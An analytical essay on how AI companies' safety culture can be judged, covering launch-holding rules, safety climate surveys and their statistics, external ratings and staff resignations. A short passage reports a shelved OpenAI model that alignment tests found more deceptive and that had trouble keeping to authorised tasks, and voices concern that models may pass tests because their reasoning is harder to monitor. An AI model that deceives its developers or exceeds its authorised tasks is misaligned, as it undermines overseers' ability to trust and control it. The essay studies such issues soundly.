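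An outsider could judge a safety team's independence by asking who sets its budget and for how long, who can dismiss its head, and whom the head can appeal to when a product executive overrules her. The team would be most independent if the board fixed its budget a year ahead, in computing power as well as money, and only the board could remove its head.

An independent safety team can lose touch with the work, and engineers can come to see safety as somebody else's job. This was the argument for breaking up OpenAI's Preparedness team. But a company can seat its safety staff next to the engineers without giving the product group control of their pay. Auditors, for example, work in their clients' offices for months while their own firm pays their salaries. They sometimes grow too close to the client, so many countries require them to rotate.

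### Promises made in advance

A company should decide how much safety evidence a launch needs well in advance, before it has booked the advertising or a competitor has released something better. It can then set the standard without knowing which launch the standard will delay. An employee with a concern can later point out that the model has not met the standard, rather than having to persuade her superiors that a result is alarming.

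Commitments about procedure may be as useful as commitments about danger. AIWI's collection includes reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions rather than the ones it released. If a company had promised at least four weeks of testing on the final version, all its staff could have seen whether it kept the promise, even if they disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

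A weakness of such promises is that whoever made them can usually withdraw them. Two decisions in 2026 show that a company can stop a release without having made a binding promise to do so, and that it can drop a promise before it has stopped anything.

### A shelved model and a dropped promise

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

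This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI, at least in the autumn of 2026. The company gave up weeks of sales in a close race. But it also had unusual reasons to be careful, because several investigations of the Hugging Face incident were under way and a second incident would have been very damaging. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do without that pressure.

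Critics objected more to OpenAI's freedom to end the delay than to the delay itself. The House Democrats asked the company to keep its existing pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of "Astra-class" models had become harder to monitor. Korbak and two colleagues want frontier companies to rule out any development that makes monitoring harder still, since a model could pass its alignment tests partly because its developers can no longer follow its reasoning.

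The dismissal of the three researchers became public three days after the news about Astra. Within one week, OpenAI gave evidence that safety findings can change its decisions and gave its staff a reason to wonder whether raising them was wise. Both events are hard to explain if one treats safety culture as a single quantity.

In 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, it removed the commitment to do this unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds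 regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. Suppose that three developers impose a 1%, 2% and 3% risk of catastrophe, or roughly 6% in total, and that the most careful one pauses. If the other two carry on as before, the total falls to about 5%. If they take over its customers and investors and become more dangerous as a result, their combined risk must rise by more than a fifth before the total exceeds 6%. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the safety research that the careful company might have shared and the chance that its pause would persuade others to follow. But it shows that Anthropic cannot justify carrying on merely because others will continue, since its stopping would also have to make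 them considerably more dangerous.

Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and most developers probably do think this. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Even Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, warned in *Time* that without a fixed line the danger might grow slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This is another form of the normalisation of deviance, in which the standard itself has been removed and nobody can measure the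 drift from it.

In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly. Keeping the promise on paper and reinterpreting it under pressure would have been misleading. But the promise was meant for a situation in which pausing would hurt the company and competitors would not pause. If a company withdraws such a promise because that situation seems near, its staff have reason to give its next promise less weight.

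As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI's decision was better for safety in the short run because it kept a particular model off the market. But it depended on the judgement of the people in charge that month. A promise that outsiders can enforce would be more durable than either company's arrangement, but no frontier AI company has accepted one that covers pausing.

### Leaks and frivolous vetoes

Executives reasonably fear that employees may give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing if the company can't punish people who share information "for safety". They also fear that if anyone can hold a launch, somebody will do so to win an argument, delay a rival team or get attention.

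Leaks damage safety as well as profit. Korbak and colleagues complain that a leak to *The Information* about hard-to-monitor model designs undermined their attempts to get companies to limit them. A company that suspects its safety staff of leaking will also share less information with them, which makes them worse at their jobs.

The available evidence suggests that good internal channels reduce leaks. According to Transformer's article, whose author has worked with many whistleblowers, they usually go to the press only after raising a concern informally, often more than once, and then failing to get it addressed through official channels. AIWI's six named cases follow the same order. But this evidence comes from people who had a concern, so it doesn't cover those who leak out of vanity or for money.

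Just-culture rules would protect an employee who raises a mistaken concern with someone on an agreed list, but not one who knowingly makes a false report or sends a model's source code to a journalist when a colleague could have dealt with the problem. Employees need to know these limits beforehand, which is why Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The list should include at least one recipient outside the company, because employees can't take a concern about the chief executive to the chief executive's staff.

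On frivolous reports in general, AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, since companies that encourage reporting may simply be better run. Still, having many reports was evidently not a sign of a company in trouble, which agrees with what Edmondson found in hospitals.

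Time limits are the main protection against frivolous vetoes. Suppose 200 people at a company can hold a launch, and ten of them do so each year for no good reason. Under the earlier assumptions, ten two-day stops would cost $40 million. If each hold instead begins with an afternoon's check at $20,000, and nine of the ten doubts are resolved by evening, the company pays $200,000 for the checks and $4 million for the one full stop. That is about a tenth as much, and the company doesn't have to decide whether anyone acted in bad faith.

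The person who raises a concern must say what she noticed and what result would satisfy her. The company must give her a reasoned answer by a set deadline. If it doesn't, the launch waits, because otherwise managers could defeat any objection by failing to answer it.

Existing deadlines for responding to concerns are much too slow to stop a release. Under OpenAI's policy, an engineer who reports a doubt two days before a launch could receive an acknowledgement on launch day and her first update four weeks later. Under the EU directive, she might wait three months. These periods suit an investigation of misconduct, where the events have already happened and somebody's reputation is at stake. A doubt about a test result needs an answer within hours from someone who can interpret it.

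Some vetoes will still be malicious, and a company can respond to a pattern of them without punishing any single objection. If the same person has held six launches, and colleagues from another team agree that none of the holds had a stated reason anyone could check, the company can fairly take away that person's power to hold launches. The person should keep the right to report concerns, because the next concern might be real.

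## Measuring safety culture with staff surveys

A company can count the launches its staff have delayed, but it has no record of the doubts they kept to themselves. To find out how often staff keep quiet, most organisations ask them, using a safety climate questionnaire. Staff rate statements about how the organisation treats safety from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers measure climate rather than culture, but a company can collect them from a thousand people in a week.

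### How researchers build a questionnaire

In 1980, the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published what is usually regarded as the first safety climate questionnaire. He started with features that earlier research had found in factories with few accidents, such as managers who took safety seriously and a pace of work that left time for precautions. He wrote 40 statements based on these features and gave them to workers in 20 Israeli factories. Workers at the same factory largely agreed with each other, and safety inspectors tended to think better of the safety programmes at factories with higher scores.

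Later questionnaires follow much the same method. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes one for American nuclear plants. The questionnaire began as 110 statements drawn from industry principles, inspections and earlier surveys. Nearly 2,900 people at 63 sites rated them on a seven-point scale. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Half of the responses suggested nine groups, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. The researchers cut 50 statements that were confusing, repetitive or unrelated to the rest, and the other half of the responses supported the nine groups.

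The nine groups overlapped heavily. Across plants, the score for management commitment had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. People who think well of their managers seem to give good marks for almost everything, so the lowest of a company's nine scores isn't strong evidence of where its main weakness is.

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, has a questionnaire with 48 questions in eight areas. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), 33 European states have used it, and worrying answers are followed up in confidential workshops with staff. American hospitals commonly use a survey from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Another hospital questionnaire, developed from one for airline cockpit crews, asks staff whether they would feel safe being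 treated there as patients. Similarly, an AI company could ask staff whether they would be happy for a competitor with the same safety practices to launch the same model.

Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that the practices an organisation follows, rather than the policies it declares, are the most relevant signs of its true priorities. Everyone at an AI company could truthfully agree that "safety is one of our values" just because the company states this on its website. The statements below are adapted from existing ones and describe practices where possible.

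| Industry | What the original asks | Version for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Whether safety takes priority over production | In the past year, my department has moved a launch date to finish a safety check. |
| Nuclear | Whether people get rewarded for reporting safety issues | The last person on my team to report a strange test result was better off for it. |
| Nuclear | Whether staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety | My team looks into results it can't explain, even when the model has passed. |
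| Aviation | Whether the respondent would speak to a colleague who acted unsafely | If someone here skipped part of a safety test, a colleague would bring it up. |
| Hospitals | Whether staff feel that their mistakes count against them | On my team, an honest mistake comes up again at the next pay review. |

Agreeing with the last statement is a bad sign. Questionnaires often include a few statements like this to catch people who tick "agree" for everything.

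Questions about respondents' own virtue are poor measures of safety culture. In the nuclear survey, the statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7. Almost everyone agreed with them, at good and bad plants alike, and they had the weakest connection with plant performance.

The length of a survey also matters. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (US National Academies, 2024) reviewed two surveys of staff at the FAA's aviation safety office. The first, in 2022, used a general inventory of organisational culture, which some staff found long and hard to relate to their work. For the second, the FAA wrote more than 80 questions about safety but gave each person a random 20, which took less than eight minutes on average to answer.

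### From individual answers to a property of the group

An engineer who says that her department moves launch dates to finish safety checks is describing the department, whereas saying that she cares about safety would describe only herself. Her account of the department is more believable if her colleagues agree, and more informative to the company if people in other departments report something different. Researchers use separate statistics to check agreement within groups and differences between them.

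The usual measure of agreement is r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If people chose at random among *A* equally likely options, the variance would be (*A*² − 1) ÷ 12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. If a department's answers have a variance of 0.6, r_wg is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 2, or 0.70. Complete agreement would give 1, and answers as scattered as random ones would give 0. Researchers often require at least 0.70 before they treat an average as describing a group.

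This threshold is less demanding than it looks, because people rarely use the whole scale. If staff at a polite company never choose the bottom two options, random answers among the other three would have a variance of only 0.67. The same observed variance of 0.6 would give an r_wg of 0.10, so the department's apparent agreement would be only slightly greater than chance.

To see whether groups differ, researchers use two intraclass correlations:

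ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (*k* − 1)MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ MSB

Here *k* is the number of respondents in each department. MSW, the mean square within groups, is the typical variance of the answers inside a department. MSB, the mean square between groups, is the variance of the department averages multiplied by *k*. If departments differed only by chance, MSB and MSW would be about equal and both correlations would be close to zero.

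Suppose ten people answer in each department, MSB is 3 and MSW is 1. ICC(1) is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17, so about 17% of the variation in individual answers is between departments and the rest is among people in the same department. ICC(2) is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. It measures how reliable the departments' averages are, meaning how closely they would match the averages from another ten people in each. This is just below the usual minimum of 0.70. With the same ICC(1), twelve people per department would be enough to reach it.

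The two figures differed widely in the nuclear survey. Morrow and colleagues report variances that, with about 46 respondents per site, imply an ICC(1) of about 0.06 and an ICC(2) of 0.73. Around 94% of the variation was between people at the same plant, so one employee's opinion would have revealed very little about the plant. The average of 46 people was still reliable enough to compare plants.

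Some questionnaires fail this kind of test. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* describes a safety culture scale that did not distinguish between plant groups that the researchers expected to differ. Either the scale was insensitive or the groups were more alike than expected, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

Staff can also agree with each other and be wrong. Before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. A survey on this point would have shown near-complete agreement, with an r_wg close to 1.

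### What an average hides

Suppose two departments, each with ten people, rate the statement "My team looks into results it can't explain." Both average 3 out of 5, but everyone in the first answers 3, while in the second five people answer 1 and five answer 5.

The variance is 0 in the first department, so r_wg is 1. In the second, the variance is 4, twice what random answers would produce, so r_wg is −1, which researchers usually record as 0. Intraclass correlations would not reveal this difference in agreement, because they depend on differences between averages and these departments have the same average.

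*The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength* (Beus, Bergman and Payne, 2010) distinguishes between a climate's level, which is how favourable people's views are, and its strength, which is how far people share them. The two departments have the same level but very different strengths, so they need different responses.

In the split department, a manager should find out who gave the low scores and who gave the high ones. If the five low scores all come from the safety testers and the five high scores from the people who build the product, the department has two safety climates. The testers may be raising problems that the builders never hear about. An average of 3 describes neither group, and a company that sees only the average would probably order mild improvements for everyone.

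The department where everyone chose the middle option is harder to interpret. Its members may look into some odd results and ignore others, but the aviation researchers note that people also choose the middle option when they aren't sure, when a question doesn't apply to them, or when they would rather not say. The nuclear survey offered a separate "do not know" answer, which removes some of this ambiguity, but people who would rather not say may still choose the middle option.

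### Whether scores predict accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of factors associated with accidents and safe behaviour at work. Groups with a better safety climate tended to have fewer accidents. The correlation was −0.39, based on 13 samples with 421 groups in total, so climate accounted for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups. For individuals' own perceptions of climate, the correlation with accidents was only −0.14.

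By comparison, no personality trait in the analysis had a correlation with accidents stronger than 0.26 in either direction. This difference is weaker evidence that safety belongs to the group than it appears, because correlations between groups tend to be stronger than correlations between individuals even when the cause is the same. Averaging over a group removes much of the luck in who gets hurt and much of the noise in people's answers.

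The group results give some reason to doubt that the correlation arises because pessimistic workers both rate safety lower and remember more accidents. It was −0.42 when the accidents came from medical or official records and only −0.21 when workers reported their own, although the second figure comes from just two studies.

A more serious problem is that most of the studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time. A poor climate may cause accidents, but an accident may also make people think less of their employer's safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated studies by whether the injuries or the climate measurement came first. For groups, injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate, and climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries. The researchers called the difference very small, and with only 10 studies in one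 set and 11 in the other, it could easily be chance.

Influence in either direction is therefore plausible, so a company that wants to know whether its safety climate predicts trouble needs survey scores collected before the trouble starts.

A correlation of −0.24 is also too weak to judge a single workplace. If scores and injuries both followed bell curves, about 58% of workplaces with a below-average climate would later have above-average injuries, compared with 42% of the others. An insurer with thousands of customers could make money from that difference, but it would be of little use to a board deciding whether to trust one company's safety department.

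Beus and colleagues also found that surveys predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so a recent score is more useful than an old one. Management commitment was the most dependable predictor, with a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. Many questionnaires included statements that don't measure climate, most often about how dangerous the job is. These made the correlation with past injuries look stronger, because dangerous jobs injure people whatever their managers are like. An AI company would make the same mistake if it asked staff whether their work could cause serious harm, because the team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons would score badly even if its safety climate were good.

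The injury figures may also be too low. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If people hide more injuries where the safety climate is poor, those workplaces will look safer than they are, as Edmondson suspected of the hospital units that detected few errors. The link between climate and injuries may then be stronger than the studies found.

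### What the nuclear survey predicted

The study of American nuclear plants is more relevant to AI companies because it measured how safely each plant ran, rather than only injuries. Morrow and colleagues collected the survey scores in the summer of 2010 and compared them with eleven measures of performance for that year and the next. These included emergency shutdowns, inspectors' findings, human errors and complaints to the regulator from people at the plant.

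Plants with better overall scores did significantly better on six of the eleven measures in 2010 and on seven in 2011. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons, so 13 is impressive, although several of the measures overlap. Only three measures had a significant correlation in both years.

Scores for questioning attitude had one of the most consistent correlations. Where staff thought their colleagues were quick to identify and report problems, fewer people complained to the regulator that year (correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48). This fits the evidence that whistleblowers usually go outside their organisation after failing to get a problem fixed internally.

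The results for 2011 don't show that culture came first. A plant with old equipment and overstretched managers might have had low scores and poor performance in both years, and the researchers did not adjust the 2011 figures for each plant's performance in 2010. They say that the study can't establish a cause, and that nobody has determined what score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. The average plant scored 5.61 out of 7, but we can't tell from this whether it was safe enough.

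The overall score had no significant correlation with the rate of industrial accidents in either year. A plant can be good at preventing falls from ladders and bad at running a reactor, or the other way round. Ordinary workplace injuries are even less related to the dangers that matter at an AI company, so the large literature on injuries is only indirect evidence that a survey would be useful there.

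### The survey before the Snorre A blowout

A 2003 survey of staff on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform operated by Statoil, gave a favourable picture of its safety culture. On 28 November 2004, the crew lost control of a well, and gas rose through the seabed beneath the platform.

Equinor Industriminne, a website about the company's history, describes crew members looking out at a boiling sea. Helicopters evacuated most of them, leaving 35 people to fight the blowout. They restarted the main generators, despite the danger of igniting the gas, and pumped drilling mud into the well until they brought it under control. The incident might have become a disaster if the wind had been slightly different.

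Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout, which described a very different organisation. Norway's petroleum regulator found that staff had not followed the company's own requirements, had assessed risks poorly and had broken the rules on well barriers, and that managers had not been involved enough.

Part of the contrast may come from the investigators' hindsight, but a more troubling explanation is that people answering a questionnaire judge their workplace by their own standards. If a crew has gradually come to accept poor risk assessments, its members can sincerely report that they assess risks well. NASA's managers would probably have given themselves good marks in 1985. The normalisation of deviance therefore lowers a crew's standards without lowering its survey score.

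An AI company can reduce this problem by asking staff what happened rather than how good it was. People may judge a statement like "We investigate anomalies properly" by whatever standard they have become used to. "In the past three months, I have seen a model pass a launch review with a test result that nobody could explain" is closer to a question of fact, though the answer still depends on people noticing.

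The survey may also have accurately described the people who answered it. World Oil (2008) attributes the loss of control to a culture of optimising business performance that had extended to safety-critical work, but credits the recovery to the imagination of the crew, who broke several safety rules to save the platform. A good crew can be given a dangerous plan, just as an AI company's safety testers could get excellent survey scores while executives set launch dates that leave no time for the tests.

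Interviews can reveal some of what a questionnaire misses. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) found that interviews and questionnaires gave different results at Norway's national rail administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough.

The Snorre A blowout is consistent with the studies that found a correlation, because with one as weak as −0.24, many workplaces with good scores will still have accidents. But it does show that a good score is weak evidence of safety. A company should investigate the causes of a bad score and keep running its audits even when its score is good.

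### Staff who are afraid to answer

People who fear punishment for raising a concern may also fear punishment for an honest answer to a survey. They may rate the culture higher than they think it deserves, or not answer at all, so survey results are most likely to be misleading at companies where the climate is worst.

The FAA used an outside organisation to keep answers to its survey anonymous, but only 37% of staff responded, compared with 70% or more in similar surveys at the NRC. FAA officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. They may be right, but employees who don't feel free to speak up are probably less likely to answer. The officials noted that respondents were spread across front-line and management jobs much like the workforce as a whole, but their opinions could still have been unrepresentative. If the 37% who responded averaged 4 out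 of 5 on a question and the rest would have averaged 3, the average for all staff would be about 3.4.

Respondents can also be identifiable even when a survey promises anonymity. The IAEA's *Safety Culture Perception Survey*, a sample report on an invented nuclear plant, describes respondents by department, type of work and supervisory post. Each category is useful for finding problems, but together they may identify one person, such as the only supervisor on an AI company's team that tests for cyberattacks.

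Even averages can reveal one person's answer. Suppose a department of eleven people averages 4.0 on a question about senior management, and the report also gives an average of 4.3 for the ten who are not managers. The eleven answers total 44 and the ten total 43, so the manager must have answered 1.

A company can protect respondents' anonymity by never reporting results for fewer than about ten people and checking that nobody can work out a smaller group's results by subtraction. An outside firm should hold the individual answers. Staff who believe their employer once searched their messages to find a leaker, as OpenAI reportedly did, have good reason to ask who can see the raw data.

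Rules like these make it impossible to report survey results for the smallest teams, where psychological safety may vary most. A team of four safety testers, for example, is too small for a reliable average or real anonymity. Someone from outside the company could interview them instead and combine their answers with those from other teams.

The National Academies suggest using the scores to start conversations, and quote an earlier report that called survey metrics "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". This may understate the value of a well-made survey, since the nuclear scores had some connection with performance. But a score of 3.2 for raising concerns doesn't show what happened to the last person who raised one, which staff might describe in a confidential workshop.

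### Catastrophes are too rare to check against

If careless AI companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and careful ones had a 0.5% chance, researchers who followed ten companies of each kind for ten years would expect one catastrophe among the careless companies and 0.5 among the careful ones. With so few catastrophes to compare, even a survey that distinguished the two groups perfectly would seem almost useless for predicting them.

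There are also too few companies. A researcher would need about 134 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24. With six, even a correlation of −0.8 would fall just short of statistical significance.

Because accidents are rare, nuclear researchers use smaller, more frequent events, such as emergency shutdowns, as substitutes. An AI company could do the same and compare its own teams instead of waiting for data on other companies. Given what Edmondson found in hospitals, it should rely more on automatically logged events, such as skipped safety tests or anomalies still open when a model launched, than on the near misses that teams report.

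Planted flaws would provide an even better test of the survey. If the company ran the exercise described earlier in enough teams, it could check whether the teams with good survey scores were the ones that noticed the flaw, mentioned it and delayed the launch. A survey that could not predict even this would be hard to defend. A good result would still only show that the survey works for flaws that someone at the company could imagine.

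## Judging AI companies from outside

A company can survey its staff, read its logs and plant flaws in its own reports. Regulators, investors and job applicants usually can't, so they have to judge its safety culture from what it publishes, how it answers questionnaires, what current and former staff say, and occasionally what it lets a visitor see.

### Promises in safety frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Its report, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 criteria, each scored from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. Three of them concern culture:

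- **Tone from the top.** The framework makes clear that the company is strongly committed to managing the risks of its models.
- **Risk culture.** The framework commits the company to building one, or describes parts of one, such as risk training and safety drills.
- **Speak-up culture.** The framework sets out whistleblowing procedures and commits the company to a culture in which employees report breaches of the rules.

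Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly for holding regular safety drills and interviewing its engineers about early signs of risk. On speak-up culture, scores ranged from 0% for six companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, to 90% for Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

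A company can score well on these criteria by making the right statements. xAI averaged 58% over the three, second to Anthropic's 63%. It earned half marks for tone partly by stating that it takes safety seriously, and half marks for risk culture by saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. It also promised in its framework to share test results, but according to SaferAI, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them.

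A low score can be just as misleading. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% for speak-up culture because OpenAI's framework does not include a commitment to protect people from retaliation for reporting problems. OpenAI makes that commitment in a separate whistleblowing policy, but SaferAI scored only the frameworks.

SaferAI's overall ranking contains almost no information about culture. Speak-up culture has so little weight that a company going from 0% to 100% on it would raise its total score by less than one percentage point.

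Written promises still have some value, because staff can point to them and outsiders can see when a company withdraws them. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which contained the commitment to pause that the company removed in February 2026.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. For the latest edition, published in July, the Institute collected public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

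The area closest to safety culture is governance and accountability, which includes a score for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy. The two organisations' results for five companies differ widely:

| Company | SaferAI score for speak-up promises | Future of Life Institute score for whistleblowing policy | Future of Life Institute grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 out of 10 | B |
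| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 out of 10 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 5.6 out of 10 | C− |
| Meta | 0% | 4.7 out of 10 | D+ |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 out of 10 | F |

Google DeepMind's framework contains nothing about speaking up, but the company described its whistleblowing policy in the questionnaire. xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers but has published no whistleblowing policy. It did not answer the questionnaire this time, so the Future of Life Institute relied on xAI's answers from the previous edition. Both scores therefore depend heavily on where a company describes its rules.

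A company can also have a good policy and still mistreat the people it is meant to protect. Meta's policy scored not far below the leaders', but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book, and each breach could cost her $50,000.

The Future of Life Institute tries to capture this with a track-record indicator that lists each company's known cases of retaliation, agreements that silence former staff, leaks, and safety-related departures. This is closer to how a culture works in practice, but larger companies and those in countries with public employment tribunals will tend to have longer lists. Google's list includes a sales employee's claim of retaliation that a London judge dismissed.

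The Institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Some reviewers counted this in the companies' favour, while others thought it left them with little to evaluate. The second group has the better argument, because a company where nobody dares to complain would also have no reported cases.

The track record also covers only evidence the Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the Hugging Face incident or the dismissal of the three safety researchers.

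The Institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it lists for the nine companies includes no such survey. Even if a company published one, the average could hide low agreement among the staff who test models, whose answers matter most. In a company of 2,000, the overall figure would be exactly 70% if 75% of the 1,800 staff who don't test models agreed, but only 25% of the 200 who test them did.

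The governance grade is harder still to interpret. Reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the grade also covers a company's legal structure. Anthropic, for example, has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much of Anthropic's B reflects the trust and how much reflects how the company treats staff who raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

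The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supported the Future of Life Institute's work on whistleblowing, asks companies for two levels of transparency. The first is to publish their whistleblowing policy, and the second is to publish evidence of how it works, such as how many reports they received and what came of them. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the first level. None has reached the second, although the Institute notes that large companies such as Microsoft and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing figures.

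The second level would be much more informative. A company can copy a good policy from a competitor, but to publish good figures it would have to persuade staff to file reports or invent the reports itself. Outsiders would still need some way to check the figures.

### The claim that 82% stayed silent

In October 2026, a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, appeared to show that most AI workers keep quiet about safety. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once.

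The question covers much more than safety. Someone who said nothing when a sales presentation exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy counts the same as an engineer who kept quiet about a failed safety test, so the share of respondents who had stayed silent about safety could be anything up to 82%. The question as reported also has no time limit, and staying silent in one meeting several years ago would count.

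The sample matters even more, because "AI workers" could mean researchers at frontier companies or anyone whose employer sells a chatbot. If the agency recruited people through its own contacts or an online panel, a large number of respondents would not make the sample representative. A marketing agency also benefits from a startling result, which is a good reason to examine the survey's method, though the result may still be right.

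The reasons people gave are plausible. Mousicos reports that 42% feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing shares in their company. OpenAI's old exit agreement made the second fear realistic for its staff. But the sample isn't known to represent frontier AI companies, so the 82% figure deserves almost no weight in judging them and can't show that one company is better than another.

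AIWI has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open only to staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they know about. The core section takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten.

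It is hard to confirm that anonymous respondents work at these companies. AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is answering, asks about details that only an insider would know, and looks for contradictory answers. It also promises to collect no metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee who notices this might decide not to take the survey.

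All questions in AIWI's survey are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it will not rank companies. This removes most of the incentive for loyal employees to make their company look good, but it also makes the survey better at showing what stops people from speaking up than where the problem is worst. Respondents choose to take part, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

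### What a resignation shows

Some employees make their views public when they leave. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In a public letter he warned of several global crises and described how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave few details about the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years. According to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), Coxon thought neither the company nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly.

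A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere, because it usually costs them a high salary and often shares. It is weaker evidence that they are right about the company, but it becomes stronger when they make a claim that others can check. For example, Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune*'s later report on the team supported this.

What the person objects to also matters. Coxon objected to how the whole industry is behaving, and an employee could agree with him even if Anthropic answered every concern within an hour and never launched a model with an unexplained test result. An employee who thinks the race is justified might leave because managers ignore test results. That resignation would reveal more about safety culture, even if it got less attention. The person's position matters too. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn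 of 2026, had led the writing of its safety reports and was well placed to see how the company handled bad news.

Counting the researchers who publicly say they resigned over safety is a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two companies each lose ten researchers a year over safety concerns. The first makes departing staff promise not to criticise it, and one of the ten speaks out. The second has no such rule, and six speak out. The second company would look six times as bad, although the only difference is that its former staff are free to talk.

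A company can also avoid public resignations over safety by hiring few people who care about it. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so few people there are likely to resign over safety. Anthropic has recruited many people who worry about catastrophe, so it should expect some of them to resign publicly.

People who stay can share the same worries. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of catastrophe from AI at around 10%. Fortune (2026) also describes a July letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers, as a sign of growing concern. The letter doesn't rely on people who have left, but it is better evidence about the industry's mood than about any one company. Signing with a thousand colleagues is also much less risky than telling a manager that a launch should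 be delayed.

### Assessors with internal access

An assessor inside the company can look for unpublished evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent experts with access to training processes, records of decisions, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. An auditor could then check, for example, whether a safety team received the computing power it was promised.

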